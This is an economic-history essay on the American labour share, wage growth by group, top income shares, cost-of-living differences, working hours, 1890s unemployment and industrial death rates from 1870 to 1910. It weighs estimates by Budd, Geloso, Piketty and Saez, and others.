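The labour share avoids most of these mismatches because it compares total pay with total income for the same people in the same year, and it needs no price index. Edward Budd started from estimates of wages and income published in 1915 by the statistician Willford King. He kept King's figures for "industry" (all private business outside farming) but replaced those for farms. King's totals implied that farmhands' average earnings roughly tripled between 1860 and 1870, but other records showed a rise of less than 2 per cent. Budd recalculated farm wages from the number of hired hands and their monthly pay, and farm income from newer estimates of agricultural production.

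He credited farmers, shopkeepers and other self-employed people with the average earnings of employees in the same sector, much as the Bureau of Labor Statistics does today. If M of a sector's N workers are employees and they earn a total of W, average pay is W ÷ M, and crediting everyone with it gives N × W ÷ M. Dividing by the sector's income, Y, and rearranging gives

labour share = (W ÷ Y) ÷ (M ÷ N).

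In industry in 1900, wages were 51.9 per cent of income and employees were 85.2 per cent of workers, so the labour share was 51.9 ÷ 0.852, or 60.9 per cent. On farms, wages were 18.5 per cent of income and a third of workers were hired hands, so the labour share was about 57 per cent. Budd averaged the two shares, weighting each by its sector's income.

He separated the sectors because farm employees earned much less than other employees. Applying the formula to the private economy in one step would credit farmers with a wage closer to a factory worker's and raise the labour share for 1900 from 60 to 67 per cent.

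The table gives his results as percentages of income. Every row except the last leaves out unpaid family workers, mainly the wives and children who helped on farms.

| | 1870 | 1880 | 1890 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages of employees only | 41.1 | 41.5 | 48.4 | 45.4 |
| Labour share, with the self-employed | 58.9 | 59.1 | 66.0 | 60.1 |
| Labour share in industry | 59.5 | 60.1 | 67.1 | 60.9 |
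| Labour share in farming | 57.9 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 57.1 |
| Labour share, with unpaid family workers too | 63.0 | 63.0 | 69.5 | 63.2 |

Crediting unpaid family workers with a hired hand's full pay probably overstates their contribution, since many worked shorter hours. Including them raises the labour share by three to four percentage points but hardly affects its trend. The labour share changed by about a point over the thirty years, so the average product wage grew about as fast as output per worker.

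Employees' wages alone did rise as a share of income, from 41 to 45 per cent, but most of that increase came from the shrinking of agriculture. Agriculture's share of private income fell from 33.5 to 19.5 per cent, and farms paid out a much smaller fraction of their income in wages than factories did, because farmers did much of the work themselves. If the wage share within each sector had stayed at its 1870 level, this shift would still have raised the national share by about 3.2 points, out of a total rise of 4.3. A farmer's son who went to work in a mill added to total wages even if he received no larger a share of what he produced.

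In their work on automation, Acemoglu and Restrepo write that labour's share of farm income fell from 33 to 17 per cent between about 1850 and 1870. They cite this as a sign of displacement, the loss of demand for labour when machines take over people's tasks. Those percentages appear to be Budd's figures for employees' wages, adjusted to hold constant the proportion of farm workers who were hired. In Budd's table, however, the adjusted share is 33 per cent in 1850, 30 in 1860 and 19 in 1870, and it does not reach 17 until 1910.

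Most of the drop in the adjusted wage share came in the decade that ended slavery. Emancipation greatly increased the number of hired farm workers, but total farm wages barely changed as a share of farm income, so adjusting for the number of hired workers produces a steep decline. The drop is therefore weak evidence about the effect of reapers and harvesters. Between 1870 and 1900, as farms continued to mechanise, the adjusted share stayed between 19 and 22 per cent.

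### The peak in 1890

The jump to 66 per cent in 1890 needs more caution than the similar figures for 1870 and 1900. It relies on King's wage and income totals for industry, and Lebergott (1964), in *Factor Shares in the Long Term*, showed how weak King's estimates were. King's total for government wages in 1870 implied an average salary of $5,000, more than twelve times what other non-farm employees earned. His farm figures implied that farmers earned less than their own hired men. Budd had left out government and rebuilt the farm estimates, but he still depended on King for trade, finance and services. King assumed that output in these sectors kept a constant ratio to urban population multiplied by average income, and he did not explain how he estimated wages there.

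King's wage totals for industry can be checked against other pay records. Dividing them by Budd's number of employees gives average annual pay of $400 in 1880, $483 in 1890 and $459 in 1900. This average rose by 21 per cent in the 1880s and fell by 5 per cent in the 1890s, while daily money wages in manufacturing rose by 12 per cent and then by 3 per cent. If King's average had risen by 12 per cent in the 1880s and industry's income had been the same, the labour share in industry would have been about 62 per cent in 1890 instead of 67 per cent. Some of the faster rise may be genuine, because people could have worked more days in 1890 than in 1880, but the comparison suggests that the 1890 peak is too high.

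Budd estimated the labour share separately, using Kuznets's figures for national output and other data on average earnings. The estimate includes unpaid family workers and gives averages for overlapping decades. The labour share was 63 per cent in 1879–88, 71 per cent in 1889–98 and 64 per cent in 1899–1908. These figures support a temporary rise, but the peak falls in the depression of the 1890s, when output may have fallen faster than pay. The method may also exaggerate the rise, because it divides output by the whole labour force, including the unemployed, but probably uses the annual earnings of those in work.

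The same estimate gives 73 per cent for 1869–78, which would imply a large fall in the labour share by 1900. Budd did not trust this figure, partly because of the doubts about output in the 1870 census. He found no evidence that the labour share of private income rose between 1870 and 1910. He also rejected the word "stability", because the share had moved so much in between.

### Did labour gain at capital's expense?

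The historian James Livingston has argued that workers were the main winners of the Gilded Age and capitalists lost. In a 2016 essay, excerpted in History News Network's *The Myth of a 'Second Gilded Age'*, he wrote that real wages outside farming rose by roughly 30 per cent between 1884 and 1896 while productivity "flatlined" and unemployment did not rise. If all this were true, income must have shifted from capital to labour. He added that businessmen of the time constantly complained about falling profit margins.

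His wage figure is plausible, if a little high. Real daily wages rose 25 per cent in the 1880s, and real hourly earnings rose another 9 per cent between 1890 and 1896. His claim about unemployment is much harder to defend. The economist J. R. Vernon estimated unemployment at 4 per cent in 1884 and 8 per cent in 1896, and other estimates for the mid-1890s exceed 10 per cent. Many workers lost their jobs in those years, though those who stayed employed did well.

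The claim that productivity was flat also conflicts with the main estimates. Long estimates that output per worker rose by 27 per cent in the 1880s. Output per hour in manufacturing grew by about 2 per cent a year from 1889 to 1913. Unemployment may explain why productivity appeared flat. If a tenth of the labour force is unemployed, dividing national output by the whole labour force gives a low figure, even if those still working produce more per hour than ever.

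Much of the shift to labour that Livingston finds depends on his choice of dates, 1884 and 1896. In Budd's estimate from Kuznets's data, the labour share was near its lowest in the decade centred on the winter of 1883–84 and near its highest in the decade centred on 1893–94. Livingston's comparison therefore captures most of the rise and leaves out the reversal that followed. The labour share rose very little between 1870 and 1900.

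Property owners as a group became richer even during the 1880s, when the labour share rose most in Budd's census figures. The share of private income that Budd did not count as pay fell from 41 to 34 per cent, but total private income grew from $7.8 billion to $11.6 billion, so property income rose from about $3.2 billion to $4.0 billion. Prices also fell, so the buying power of property income rose by about 40 per cent.

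The businessmen's complaints could still have been justified. According to Long, capital per wage earner in manufacturing roughly doubled in the 1880s, although the true increase was probably smaller because the 1880 census missed some capital. With income spread over so much more capital, a manufacturer could earn less on each dollar he had invested while the owners of capital together earned more than ever.

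## How were the gains divided?

Most groups of Americans gained from growth between 1870 and 1900, but some gained much more than others. Factory workers' average pay rose faster than labourers' pay, hired farmhands gained least, and southern wages stayed well below northern ones. By 1910 the richest 1 per cent received a larger share of national income than in 1870. This held back everyone else's income, but by much less than growth raised it.

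### Wages by group

Geloso's seminar slides, *The First Egalitarian Enrichment* (2025), list price-adjusted annual growth rates for several groups. The table shows his rates for 1870 to 1900 converted into thirty-year totals.

| | Growth per year | Total, 1870–1900 |
|---|---|---|
| Worker compensation | 2.00% | 81% |
| Unskilled wages, two series | 1.28% and 1.42% | 46% and 53% |
| Farm workers' wages | 0.53% | 17% |
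| Farmers' incomes | 1.3% to 1.8% | 47% to 71% |
| Output per head | 2.10% | 87% |

The compensation series is probably Officer's, for production workers in manufacturing. Its total increase of 81 per cent is well above the 47 to 67 per cent that the studies by Long, Rees and Jacobs, and Douglas imply, presumably because it uses a different price index. Comparisons between groups are more reliable than the totals, as long as Geloso used the same prices throughout. On his figures, a factory worker who earned twice as much as a farmhand in 1870 would have earned about three times as much in 1900.

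Part of this divergence comes from comparing an average with a single type of job. Average factory pay includes the gains of workers who moved to better-paid industries. But a wage series for labourers leaves out those who became machinists, and one for farmhands leaves out those who moved to town. Many people left hired farm work, so the slow growth of farm wages describes the prospects only of those who stayed.

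Within factories, labourers kept up with skilled men better than the table suggests. Long (1960), in *Wages by Occupational and Individual Characteristics*, compared labourers with blacksmiths, carpenters, engineers, machinists and painters. In the Aldrich data, labourers earned 57 per cent as much as these skilled men in 1870 and 59 per cent as much in 1890. In the Weeks data, the ratio fell from 63 per cent in 1860 to 58 per cent in 1870 and was the same in 1880. Most of the slight widening that Long found between 1860 and 1890 thus took place in the Civil War decade.

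His figures for large cities are less favourable to labourers. Between 1870 and 1890, their pay in Bulletin 18 fell from $1.75 to $1.56 a day, while that of bricklayers and masons rose from $3.51 to $3.88. Since the cost of living fell by about 30 per cent, labourers could buy roughly 27 per cent more in 1890 than in 1870, and bricklayers 58 per cent more. Labourers gained in both sets of records, but whether they fell behind depends on the records used. Long's data also stop in 1890, so they do not show what happened to the gap during the depression that followed.

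Women in factories earned a little under 60 per cent as much as men. A federal survey in 1885, which covered more than 28,000 women, found average daily pay of $1.71 for men, $1.00 for women and 59 cents for children and youths. The gap varied widely between industries, with women earning 29 per cent as much as men in box-making and 80 per cent as much in clock and watch factories. These comparisons cover all the men and women in an industry, who often did different jobs.

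The evidence on whether women's pay caught up with men's comes from a few textile mills and shows no general trend. In cotton, women's pay rose from 58 per cent of men's in 1870 to 68 per cent in 1890. In wool it fell from 93 to 80 per cent, though it briefly exceeded men's pay around 1880.

### The South

Much of the gap between southern and northern factory pay opened during the Civil War decade. Long (1960), in *Wages by Industry and Region*, compared annual earnings in 17 manufacturing industries. In the median industry, southern workers earned 86 per cent as much as workers in the Middle Atlantic states in 1860 and only 68 per cent as much in 1870. Southern pay then grew slightly faster than northern pay, reaching 74 per cent of the Middle Atlantic level by 1890. Workers on the Pacific coast still earned about a third more than those in the Middle Atlantic states in 1890.

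Skilled men's pay in southern cities fell relative to pay in eastern cities. Boilermakers in the two southern cities in Bulletin 18 earned 59 per cent more than those in eastern cities in 1870, probably because few local men had the skill. By 1890 they earned only 10 per cent more. In the building trades, median southern pay fell from 87 to 76 per cent of the eastern level. These comparisons do not adjust for local prices, so the gap in living standards may have been smaller or larger than the gap in pay.

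Most Black southerners worked on farms, so factory wages are a poor measure of how they fared. After emancipation, white landowners kept nearly all the land, and many freed families farmed it as sharecroppers. The landowner provided a plot and often a mule, tools and seed, and took a share of the crop, commonly half. A family without savings had to buy food on credit until the harvest. The landowner or a local merchant sold it to them at high prices and held a legal claim on their cotton as security. When cotton prices fell, a family could work all year and end it in debt. Many poor white families farmed on similar terms.

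State laws made it harder for Black workers to leave for better pay. Vagrancy laws let sheriffs arrest people without jobs. "Enticement" laws punished employers who hired away another employer's workers, and several states imposed heavy licence fees on agents who recruited labour for other regions. Southern states also leased convicts, most of them Black, to mines, railways and plantations.

Such laws could keep pay low even for workers who were never arrested. If a planter pays $10 a month and his neighbour is willing to pay $12, competition should push the wage towards $12, but a fine for enticement discourages the neighbour from making the offer. The economic historian Robert Higgs has argued that planters competed for labour anyway, and that this competition allowed Black incomes to rise despite the coercion. Those incomes started very low because slavery had left people with almost no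 property and little schooling.

Even the number of Black southerners is uncertain. In a discussion recorded in the Hoover Institution's *The First Egalitarian Enrichment* (2025), Geloso said that the 1870 census missed 15 to 25 per cent of them, and that the share missed fell to a little under 10 per cent by the 1910s. An average income for 1870 that leaves out so many of the country's poorest people will be too high.

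### How economists estimate top incomes

Nobody has estimated the share of income going to the richest Americans for any year between 1870 and 1910. The estimates for 1870 and 1910 also come from different kinds of evidence.

Economists estimate the distribution of income in 1870 from a "social table" by Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson, which divides the population into occupations and classes and gives the number of people in each and their estimated average income. Adding up the groups' incomes gives total income, and ranking the groups by average income shows how it was distributed. By this estimate, the top 1 per cent received 9.8 per cent of income and the top 10 per cent received 39.3 per cent.

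Thomas Piketty and Emmanuel Saez built the standard series of top income shares from federal tax returns, but the income tax began only in 1913. As Geloso explains in Econlib's *Did Inequality Fall Between 1870 and 1910?*, Piketty estimated the 1910 figures by projecting back the top 1 per cent's share from 1913 and the top 10 per cent's share from 1917. His estimates for 1910 were 17.8 per cent for the top 1 per cent and 40.6 per cent for the top 10.

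Geloso, Magness and colleagues concluded in *How Pronounced is the U-Curve?* (2022) that the Piketty and Saez series overstates inequality before 1960. They objected to its treatment of people who filed no tax return, including state and local government employees, who did not have to file until 1938. They also thought its figure for total income was too low. Piketty and Saez set that figure at 80 per cent of personal income in the national accounts, excluding government transfers, but their own data averaged 82.7 per cent for the later years they used as a guide. That correction alone would reduce a 40 per cent share to 38.7 per cent. With all the revisions, projected back in the same way, the shares for 1910 are 15.8 per cent for the top 1 per cent and 35.5 per cent for the top 10 per cent.

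In both versions the top 1 per cent's share rose steeply after 1870, but the top 10 per cent's share either rose by about a point or fell by nearly four. The share of the next 9 per cent therefore fell, from 29.5 per cent of income in 1870 to between 19.7 and 22.8 per cent in 1910. Such a large fall among prosperous merchants, lawyers and farmers is surprising, and it may partly reflect the change of source. A social table that gives everyone in an occupation the same income misses the few who earned a fortune, while tax returns record them individually. If the 1870 figure for the top 1 per cent is therefore too low, their share rose by less than these estimates show.

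In *Unequal Gains*, Lindert and Williamson date the great increases in American inequality to the years between 1774 and 1860 and the period since the 1970s. Both increases widened gaps at every level of income. In an article for VoxEU, they describe inequality from 1870 to the First World War as a high plateau with no large long-term change. By their account, the Gilded Age was very unequal, but much of its inequality dated from before the Civil War.

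The top 1 per cent's share of income can also look ordinary in a poor society where a small elite takes most of what it can. In *The Hidden Great Levelling*, Irarrázaval (2026) measures the top 1 per cent's share of a country's surplus, the income left after everyone's subsistence. Suppose 100 people have an average income of 100 and each needs 70 to survive. If the richest person receives 1,500, that is 15 per cent of all income but nearly half of the surplus. If average income were 200, the same 15 per cent share of income would be less than a quarter of the surplus. Irarrázaval cites the United States under Jim Crow, the southern system of racial segregation and disfranchisement, as one case where an unremarkable top share hides this kind of concentration.

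### Growth against distribution

A larger share for the rich does not necessarily leave others poorer, because total income may grow. The two effects separate neatly. For any fixed fraction of the population,

growth in the group's average income = growth in overall average income × change in the group's share.

Geloso puts growth in average income between 1870 and 1910 at 1.9 to 2.0 per cent a year. The lower rate multiplies income by 2.12 over forty years. On the revised tax figures, the share of everyone outside the top 1 per cent fell from 90.2 to 84.2 per cent, which is a factor of 0.933. Their average income therefore rose by a factor of

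2.12 × 0.933 = 1.98.

Using the Piketty and Saez figures, their share fell to 0.911 times its starting level, and their income rose to 1.93 times its starting level. The table shows the same calculation for other groups.

| | Share in 1870 | Share in 1910 | Average income in 1910 (1870 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 per cent, Geloso | 9.8% | 15.8% | 3.43 |
| Top 1 per cent, Piketty and Saez | 9.8% | 17.8% | 3.86 |
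| Other 99 per cent, Geloso | 90.2% | 84.2% | 1.98 |
| Other 99 per cent, Piketty and Saez | 90.2% | 82.2% | 1.93 |
| Bottom 90 per cent, Geloso | 60.7% | 64.5% | 2.25 |
| Bottom 90 per cent, Piketty and Saez | 60.7% | 59.4% | 2.08 |

Average income outside the top 1 per cent roughly doubled on either estimate. If the top 1 per cent's share of income had stayed at its 1870 level and growth had been the same, everyone else would have had 7 to 10 per cent more income in 1910. The dispute over tax data affects estimates of their living standards much less than the growth rate does. Growth of 1.7 instead of 1.9 per cent a year would have reduced their 1910 income by about as much as the whole rise in the top share did.

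The richest 1 per cent more than tripled their incomes and received between a fifth and a quarter of the growth in income per head. Labour's share of income hardly changed between 1870 and 1900, so a general shift from wages to profits is unlikely to explain their gains. Property income may have become more concentrated, or some salaries may have become very large.

This arithmetic assumes that growth would have been the same however income was divided. Growth might have been slower under a more equal distribution if the prospect of a fortune encouraged people to build railways and steelworks, or faster if monopolies held back their competitors. We can't tell which from income shares alone.

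### Different prices for rich and poor

The comparison between rich and poor so far uses money incomes. But the poor spent much of their income on bread and flour while the rich hired servants, and bread and flour prices moved differently from servants' wages. Geloso and Lindert (2020), in *Relative costs of living, for richer and poorer, 1688–1914*, built separate price indexes for the two groups.

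Geloso and Lindert started from two American household budgets. One belonged to a canal labourer in Philadelphia in 1831, at around the 15th percentile of incomes, and the other to a senior federal clerk in Washington in 1816–17, between the 90th and 95th. The labourer's family spent 31 per cent of its budget on grain products and other staples such as potatoes, while the clerk's spent about a tenth. They repeated the exercise with budgets for richer and poorer households in England in 1688.

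To calculate each group's cost of living, they raised the price of every good to the power of its share in the budget and multiplied the results:

cost of living = p₁^a₁ × p₂^a₂ × p₃^a₃ × …

Each p is a price relative to a base year and each a is a budget share. The formula assumes households keep spending the same fraction of their money on each good when prices change. If staple prices fall by a third and nothing else changes, the labourer's cost of living falls by about 12 per cent and the clerk's by about 4 per cent. The clerk's cost of living therefore rises by about 9 per cent relative to the labourer's.

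Prices in the United States moved in favour of the poor. Between 1870 and 1900, the cost of living fell by 45 per cent for the labourer's budget and by 37 per cent for the clerk's. With the English budgets, the falls were 44 and 40 per cent. Geloso and Lindert attribute most of the shift between 1800 and 1912 to cheaper grain and the rising cost of services, which depended on wages.

Adjusting for each group's prices considerably reduces the measured rise in inequality. The average income of the top 1 per cent was 10.8 times that of everyone else in 1870 and 22.9 times in 1913, an increase of 112 per cent. After the adjustment, the increase was 95 per cent with the English budgets and 75 per cent with the American ones. The gap still widened greatly, but these estimates use a higher income share for the top 1 per cent than Geloso's revised series does.

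Several features of the indexes probably exaggerate the shift. Geloso and Lindert had no price series for many luxuries, such as furnishings and children's toys, so they used input prices, weighted half labour, a quarter wood and a quarter cloth. If furniture makers became more efficient, furniture would have become cheaper relative to its inputs, but the index would not show this. They acknowledge that this probably biases the trend in luxury prices upwards. Their prices also come mostly from cities, where staple grains became cheaper much faster than on farms. They expect the change was much less favourable to the poor in the countryside, where many families grew their own food. A government clerk's budget from 1816 is also only a rough guide to how a millionaire spent money in 1900.

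Money incomes show how much of any one basket rich and poor people can buy, whereas incomes adjusted for class-specific prices show how much each group can buy of what it normally consumes. When wages rise, a rich family that employs a cook finds its way of life more expensive, but it can still buy just as much bread as before. Geloso and Lindert regard their measure as a complement to the usual one. It makes more sense for comparing living standards than for comparing the power that money gives people over each other.

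### Geloso's case for egalitarian growth

Geloso goes further than in his work with Lindert, arguing that after a series of adjustments, the bottom 90 per cent gained as much as the top 1 per cent between 1870 and 1910, and more than the top 10 per cent. His main measure is the average income of the top 1 per cent divided by that of the bottom 90 per cent. It rises by 85 per cent on the Piketty and Saez figures and by 52 per cent on his own. His largest adjustment, for the prices each class paid, reduces the 52 per cent rise to 26 per cent.

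Adjusting for the sizes of richer and poorer households counts against his argument. It slightly lowers the estimated level of inequality but makes the estimated growth faster, and the 52 per cent figure rises to 60.

The census undercount can make the progress of the poor look smaller than it was. If the 1870 census missed the poorest people in a town and the 1910 census counted them, the poor would seem better off in 1870 than they were. Geloso assumes that the 1870 census missed 5 or 10 per cent of the population, mostly poor people, and that later censuses missed fewer. This assumption lowers the increase from 33 per cent to between 21 and 23 per cent in a calculation that already includes household size and class prices.

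Geloso makes a related adjustment for people who died during the census year. They had lived on the household's income for part of the year, but the census-taker did not count them. Such deaths were more common among the poor, and the gap narrowed over time. The adjustment takes another 3 to 4 percentage points off the increase. At the Hoover Institution seminar, a participant asked whether the two corrections counted some of the same people twice, since the census might have missed people because they had died. Geloso agreed that some double counting was possible and said he also presented the corrections separately.

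The adjustment for longer lives drew the strongest objections. Geloso imagined a ten-year-old in 1870 who expected to live to about 52 but would live to 58. He calculated the annual payment that would compensate this person for giving up the extra years as 6 to 8 per cent of average income in an 1892 survey of Maine workers. Adding to income the amount by which the poor gained more than the rich reduces the rise in inequality from 52 to 41 per cent. The economist John Cochrane replied that a longer life was valuable but was "not market income", and joked that one might as well credit the rural poor with the value of clean air. Geloso said he would probably remove the table from his book. *The Great Enrichment* (Geloso 2027) still has a chapter on lifetime earnings, which could describe the gain without adding it to income.

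Another weakness of the calculation is that Geloso had no data on how long rich and poor people lived. He instead compared the shortest-lived 90 per cent of the population with the longest-lived 10 per cent, assuming that long life and high income went together reasonably well. But many poor people lived to 80 and some rich people died young, so the narrowing gap between short and long lives need not match the gap between poor and rich.

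Immigration affected measured inequality by changing the mix of workers. Immigrants in manufacturing earned about 94 per cent as much as native-born workers in 1870 and 89 per cent in 1909, as more of them came from poorer countries. Geloso found no sign that pay gaps between particular national groups and native-born white Americans were growing. Removing the effect of the changing mix lowers the rise in inequality from 17 to 14 per cent in a version of the estimate that includes longevity and class prices. The lower figure applies to a hypothetical population with a constant mix of origins, and incomes were more unequal in the actual population of 1910, which included the new immigrants.

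Geloso's last adjustment concerns tax evasion. Before the Second World War, the federal tax authorities accepted returns below $5,000 without inspection but checked the rich closely. Delaware enforced its own income tax more strictly. Between 1926 and 1938, it received about 21 times as many returns as the federal government did from people in the state with incomes under $2,000, but roughly the same number from the very rich. In the five states he examined, federal data gave the top 1 per cent a share about 20 per cent higher than state data did. He applied a cautious correction of 5 per cent, which removes another 4 to 5 percentage points from the increase. A seminar participant objected that he had neglected the size of fines, which should deter evasion as much as the chance of getting caught.

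Evidence from the 1920s and 1930s is of doubtful relevance to 1910. No federal income tax existed then, and the tax of 1913 exempted the first $3,000 of income, several times a factory worker's annual pay, so most Americans still had no federal income tax to evade. Geloso also takes total income from national accounts, so his total may include wages missing from tax returns.

The next table shows each adjustment as a percentage change in the 1910 ratio of top to bottom incomes relative to 1870.

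| Adjustment | Effect on the ratio | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Prices by class | −17% | The measure: from money to each group's buying power |
| Household size | +6% | The measure: from households to people |
| Census undercount | −7% to −9% | Measured income |
| Deaths in the census year | −2% to −3% | Measured income |
| Longer lives | −7% | The measure: from income to welfare |
| Immigration | −3% | The measure: from the actual population to a constant mix |
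| Tax evasion | −4% | Measured income |

The three corrections to measured income reduce the rise in the ratio from Geloso's 52 per cent to about 30 per cent. Adjusting for household size raises it to about 37 per cent. Adjusting for class prices then lowers it to 13 per cent, for immigration to 10 per cent, and for longer lives to about 2 per cent. Most of the rise therefore remains in a comparison of money incomes, and it nearly disappears only if one also accepts the changes in what is being measured.

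Geloso's own final range is slightly lower, from a fall of 1.4 per cent to a rise of 1.0 per cent, but he seems to have adjusted for immigration twice. In his last table, the figure after the undercount step matches one in an earlier table that he had already adjusted for immigration, and he then subtracts the effect again. Subtracting it once gives a rise of roughly 1 to 4 per cent. The choice of starting series matters more, since the same percentage adjustments applied to the Piketty and Saez series leave a rise of about 25 per cent.

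His claim about the top 10 per cent is better supported. Their income relative to the bottom 90 per cent fell by 15 per cent on his revised tax figures, before any of the adjustments in the table. It rose by 5 per cent on the Piketty and Saez figures, but fell by about 13 per cent when those figures are adjusted for class-specific prices alone. A modest narrowing between the richest tenth and everyone else is plausible, although it still depends on combining a social table with tax records.

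Geloso also argues that the United States combined fast growth and equality better than any other country he examined. One of his reasons is that prices did not favour the poor in Britain as they did in America. This conflicts with Geloso and Lindert's finding that the relative cost of a richer lifestyle rose in England too, by 16 to 21 per cent between 1867 and 1911.

Even if the bottom 90 per cent as a whole did as well as the top 1 per cent, some of its members may have done worse than others, since the group included machinists, farm owners, labourers and sharecroppers. The economist Michael Boskin asked at the seminar whether Geloso could compare the middle of the distribution with the bottom tenth. Geloso had tried, but found that it required assumptions "way too heroic" to publish. Wage records are therefore the best evidence on the poorest workers, and in Geloso's list the pay of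 farm workers grew a quarter as fast as output per head.

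## Did working people live better?

By most measures, working people lived better in 1900 than in 1870, though daily wage series leave out many of the changes in their lives. They worked slightly shorter hours, lived longer and sent fewer of their children out to work. But those who lost their jobs in a depression could lose a decade's gains, soft-coal mines became deadlier in the 1890s, and boys born in these decades probably grew up no taller than their fathers.

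### Hours and leisure

In 1870 factory hands typically worked a little over ten hours a day, six days a week. An encyclopedia article on working hours by the economic historian Robert Whaples gives an average week of 61.1 hours in the Weeks returns and 63.0 in the Aldrich data. By 1899 the average was 59.6 hours in the Census of Manufactures. Atack and Bateman (1992) used a sample of individual firms in *How Long Was the Workday in 1880?* and found an average day of almost exactly ten hours in 1880. Long put the average at ten hours in 1890, and thought it had fallen by at most 7 per cent since 1860.

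Because hours fell, hourly pay rose a little faster than daily pay. If real daily pay rose by 67 per cent between 1870 and 1900, real hourly pay rose by 71 per cent using the Weeks figures for hours and 77 per cent using the Aldrich figures.

Rees and Jacobs worked out how much of such a gain workers took as free time. Between 1890 and 1913, real hourly earnings rose by 41.8 per cent and real daily earnings by 32.3 per cent. With unchanged hours, daily earnings would also have risen by 41.8 per cent, so

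share taken as goods = 32.3 ÷ 41.8 = 77 per cent,

and the other 23 per cent went to leisure. This ignores any increase in holidays. Using annual earnings in place of daily earnings would count holidays, and it raises the share for leisure to 36 per cent. But factories may have closed on some of those extra days in 1913 because orders were slack, so Rees and Jacobs treated 36 per cent as an upper limit.

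Most of this leisure came after 1900. The same calculation gives about 10 per cent for 1890 to 1900, and 6 to 12 per cent for 1870 to 1900, depending on the figure used for hours in 1870. Terence Powderly, who led the Knights of Labor, the largest union of the 1880s, thought that low incomes forced men to accept long hours, and that they wanted a shorter day only if their daily pay stayed the same. The economic historian William Sundstrom describes research by Dora Costa, which found that the highest-paid workers of the 1890s did tend to work the shortest hours. Comparisons of daily pay therefore understate the gap between well-paid and badly paid workers.

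The factory figures may be misleading for the country as a whole. Farm work was seasonal, and a farmhand who moved to a mill had to work all year round. Whaples cites an estimate by Robert Margo that average annual hours across the economy rose by around 10 per cent over the nineteenth century, partly for this reason. Some of the extra income people gained by leaving farming was therefore payment for extra work. Among formerly enslaved people, however, annual hours of work per head fell by 26 to 35 per cent with the end of slavery, a gain that wage series cannot capture.

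Even after these changes, working people had little free time. The economic historian Robert Fogel estimated that a typical male head of household in 1880 had 1.8 hours of leisure a day, averaged over the year. Records of working hours also omit housework. The feminist writer Charlotte Gilman estimated that cooking and looking after the kitchen took 42 hours a week, and Lebergott, in *Wages and Working Conditions*, finds early household studies consistent with that figure.

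### Lost work

Most early records give a factory's scheduled hours, so they miss laid-off men and the short weeks that employers imposed in slumps. Nobody counted the unemployed every year in the nineteenth century, so economists have had to infer their number from estimates of output. The three main series all show high unemployment for most of the 1890s, but their rates differ greatly. The figures below are percentages of the labour force. Whitten, in *The Depression of 1893*, reproduces the Lebergott and Romer rates, and a blogger writing as Lord Keynes (2012), in *US Unemployment, 1869–1899*, reproduces Vernon's.

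| | Vernon | Romer | Lebergott |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1892 | 4.3 | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| 1893 | 5.5 | 8.1 | 11.7 |
| 1894 | 7.7 | 12.3 | 18.4 |
| 1895 | 6.5 | 11.1 | 13.7 |
| 1896 | 8.2 | 12.0 | 14.5 |
| 1897 | 7.5 | 12.4 | 14.5 |
| 1898 | 8.0 | 11.6 | 12.4 |
| 1899 | 6.2 | 8.7 | 6.5 |

Lebergott estimated the labour force and employment separately and took the difference as unemployment. As the economist Christina Romer pointed out, any error in his employment figures therefore carries over into the unemployment rate. The most likely error, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, was his assumption that when output fell 10 per cent below its trend, employment did too. In practice, employers keep some workers on with less to do. Suppose that 96 out of 100 people in the labour force have jobs and output falls by 10 per cent. Lebergott's assumption leaves 86 in work and an unemployment rate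 of nearly 14 per cent. If employment falls by only 6 per cent, about 90 are still in work and the rate is about 10 per cent. This makes Romer's lower figures for the mid-1890s more believable.

Of the three series, only Vernon's (1994), in *Unemployment Rates in Postbellum America*, covers the 1870s. He estimated unemployment from the gap between actual output and what the economy could have produced with normal employment. By his estimates, unemployment rose from 4 per cent in 1873 to 8.25 per cent in 1878. It averaged 6.8 per cent for 1874 to 1879 and 7.2 per cent for 1893 to 1898, so the two depressions look about equally bad and much milder than the 1930s. His figures for the 1890s are lower than Romer's. If his method understates the 1870s by as much, the 1878 peak was nearer 13 per cent.

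Unemployment rose between 1875 and 1878 even though national output was growing, which Lord Keynes finds puzzling. But output had to grow by about 4 per cent a year just to keep unemployment from rising, because the labour force was growing by well over 2 per cent a year and output per worker was also rising.

These national rates probably understate wage earners' risk of unemployment. Equitable Growth's *Historical Nonfarm Unemployment Statistics* assumes that people in the countryside could always find some work as hired hands, so all the unemployed were non-farm workers in towns. On that debatable assumption, Romer's national rate of 12.3 per cent for 1894 becomes about 21 per cent of the non-farm labour force.

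Allowing for unemployment changes the wage record of the 1890s considerably. According to Rees and Jacobs, real daily earnings in manufacturing were 4 per cent higher in 1897 than in 1892. Averaged over both employed and unemployed workers, those earnings fell 5 per cent using Romer's unemployment rates, fell 8 per cent using Lebergott's, and rose 1 per cent using Vernon's. Unemployment makes little difference to the change from 1870 to 1900, because it was fairly low in both years, at about 3.5 and 5 per cent.

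For a single family the loss could be much larger than these averages. Take a man on the average factory wage, which in 1914 dollars was $1.58 a day in 1890 and $1.77 in 1900. He works 300 days in 1890, but in 1900 his mill shuts for ten weeks, or 60 working days:

300 × $1.58 = $474 in 1890,

240 × $1.77 = $425 in 1900.

If a man worked a full year in 1890 but was idle for ten weeks in 1900, his income fell by 10 per cent even though his daily pay rose by 12 per cent. A little over five idle weeks would have cancelled the decade's gain. Even with ten idle weeks, he had a third more to spend in 1900 than the $318 a full year's work brought in 1870, when average pay was about $1.06 a day in the same dollars.

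Idle weeks were common even in good years. Lebergott estimates that non-farm employees who worked throughout 1900 earned an average of $573 in 1914 dollars, and that unemployment reduced the average for all non-farm employees to $523. The average loss was 9 per cent, or more than four weeks' pay, but it could have been uneven, with two workers in five losing about ten weeks' pay and the rest losing nothing.

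### Dangerous work

Coal mining and railways accounted for half of all deaths at work in 1900, according to Lebergott. *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*, by the economic historian Mark Aldrich, compares American death rates in both industries with British ones. The table gives deaths per thousand workers per year. The mining figures are averages for 1890–94 and 1900–04, and the railway figures are for 1889 and 1901.

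| | Around 1890 | Around 1901 |
|---|---|---|
| American hard-coal miners | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| American soft-coal miners | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| British coal miners | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| American train crews | 8.5 | 7.4 |
| British train crews | 4.3 | 2.2 |

At the 1889 death rate, a man who worked on American train crews for twenty years had about a one in six chance of dying on the job. A soft-coal miner had about a one in fifteen chance over twenty years, based on a later death rate.

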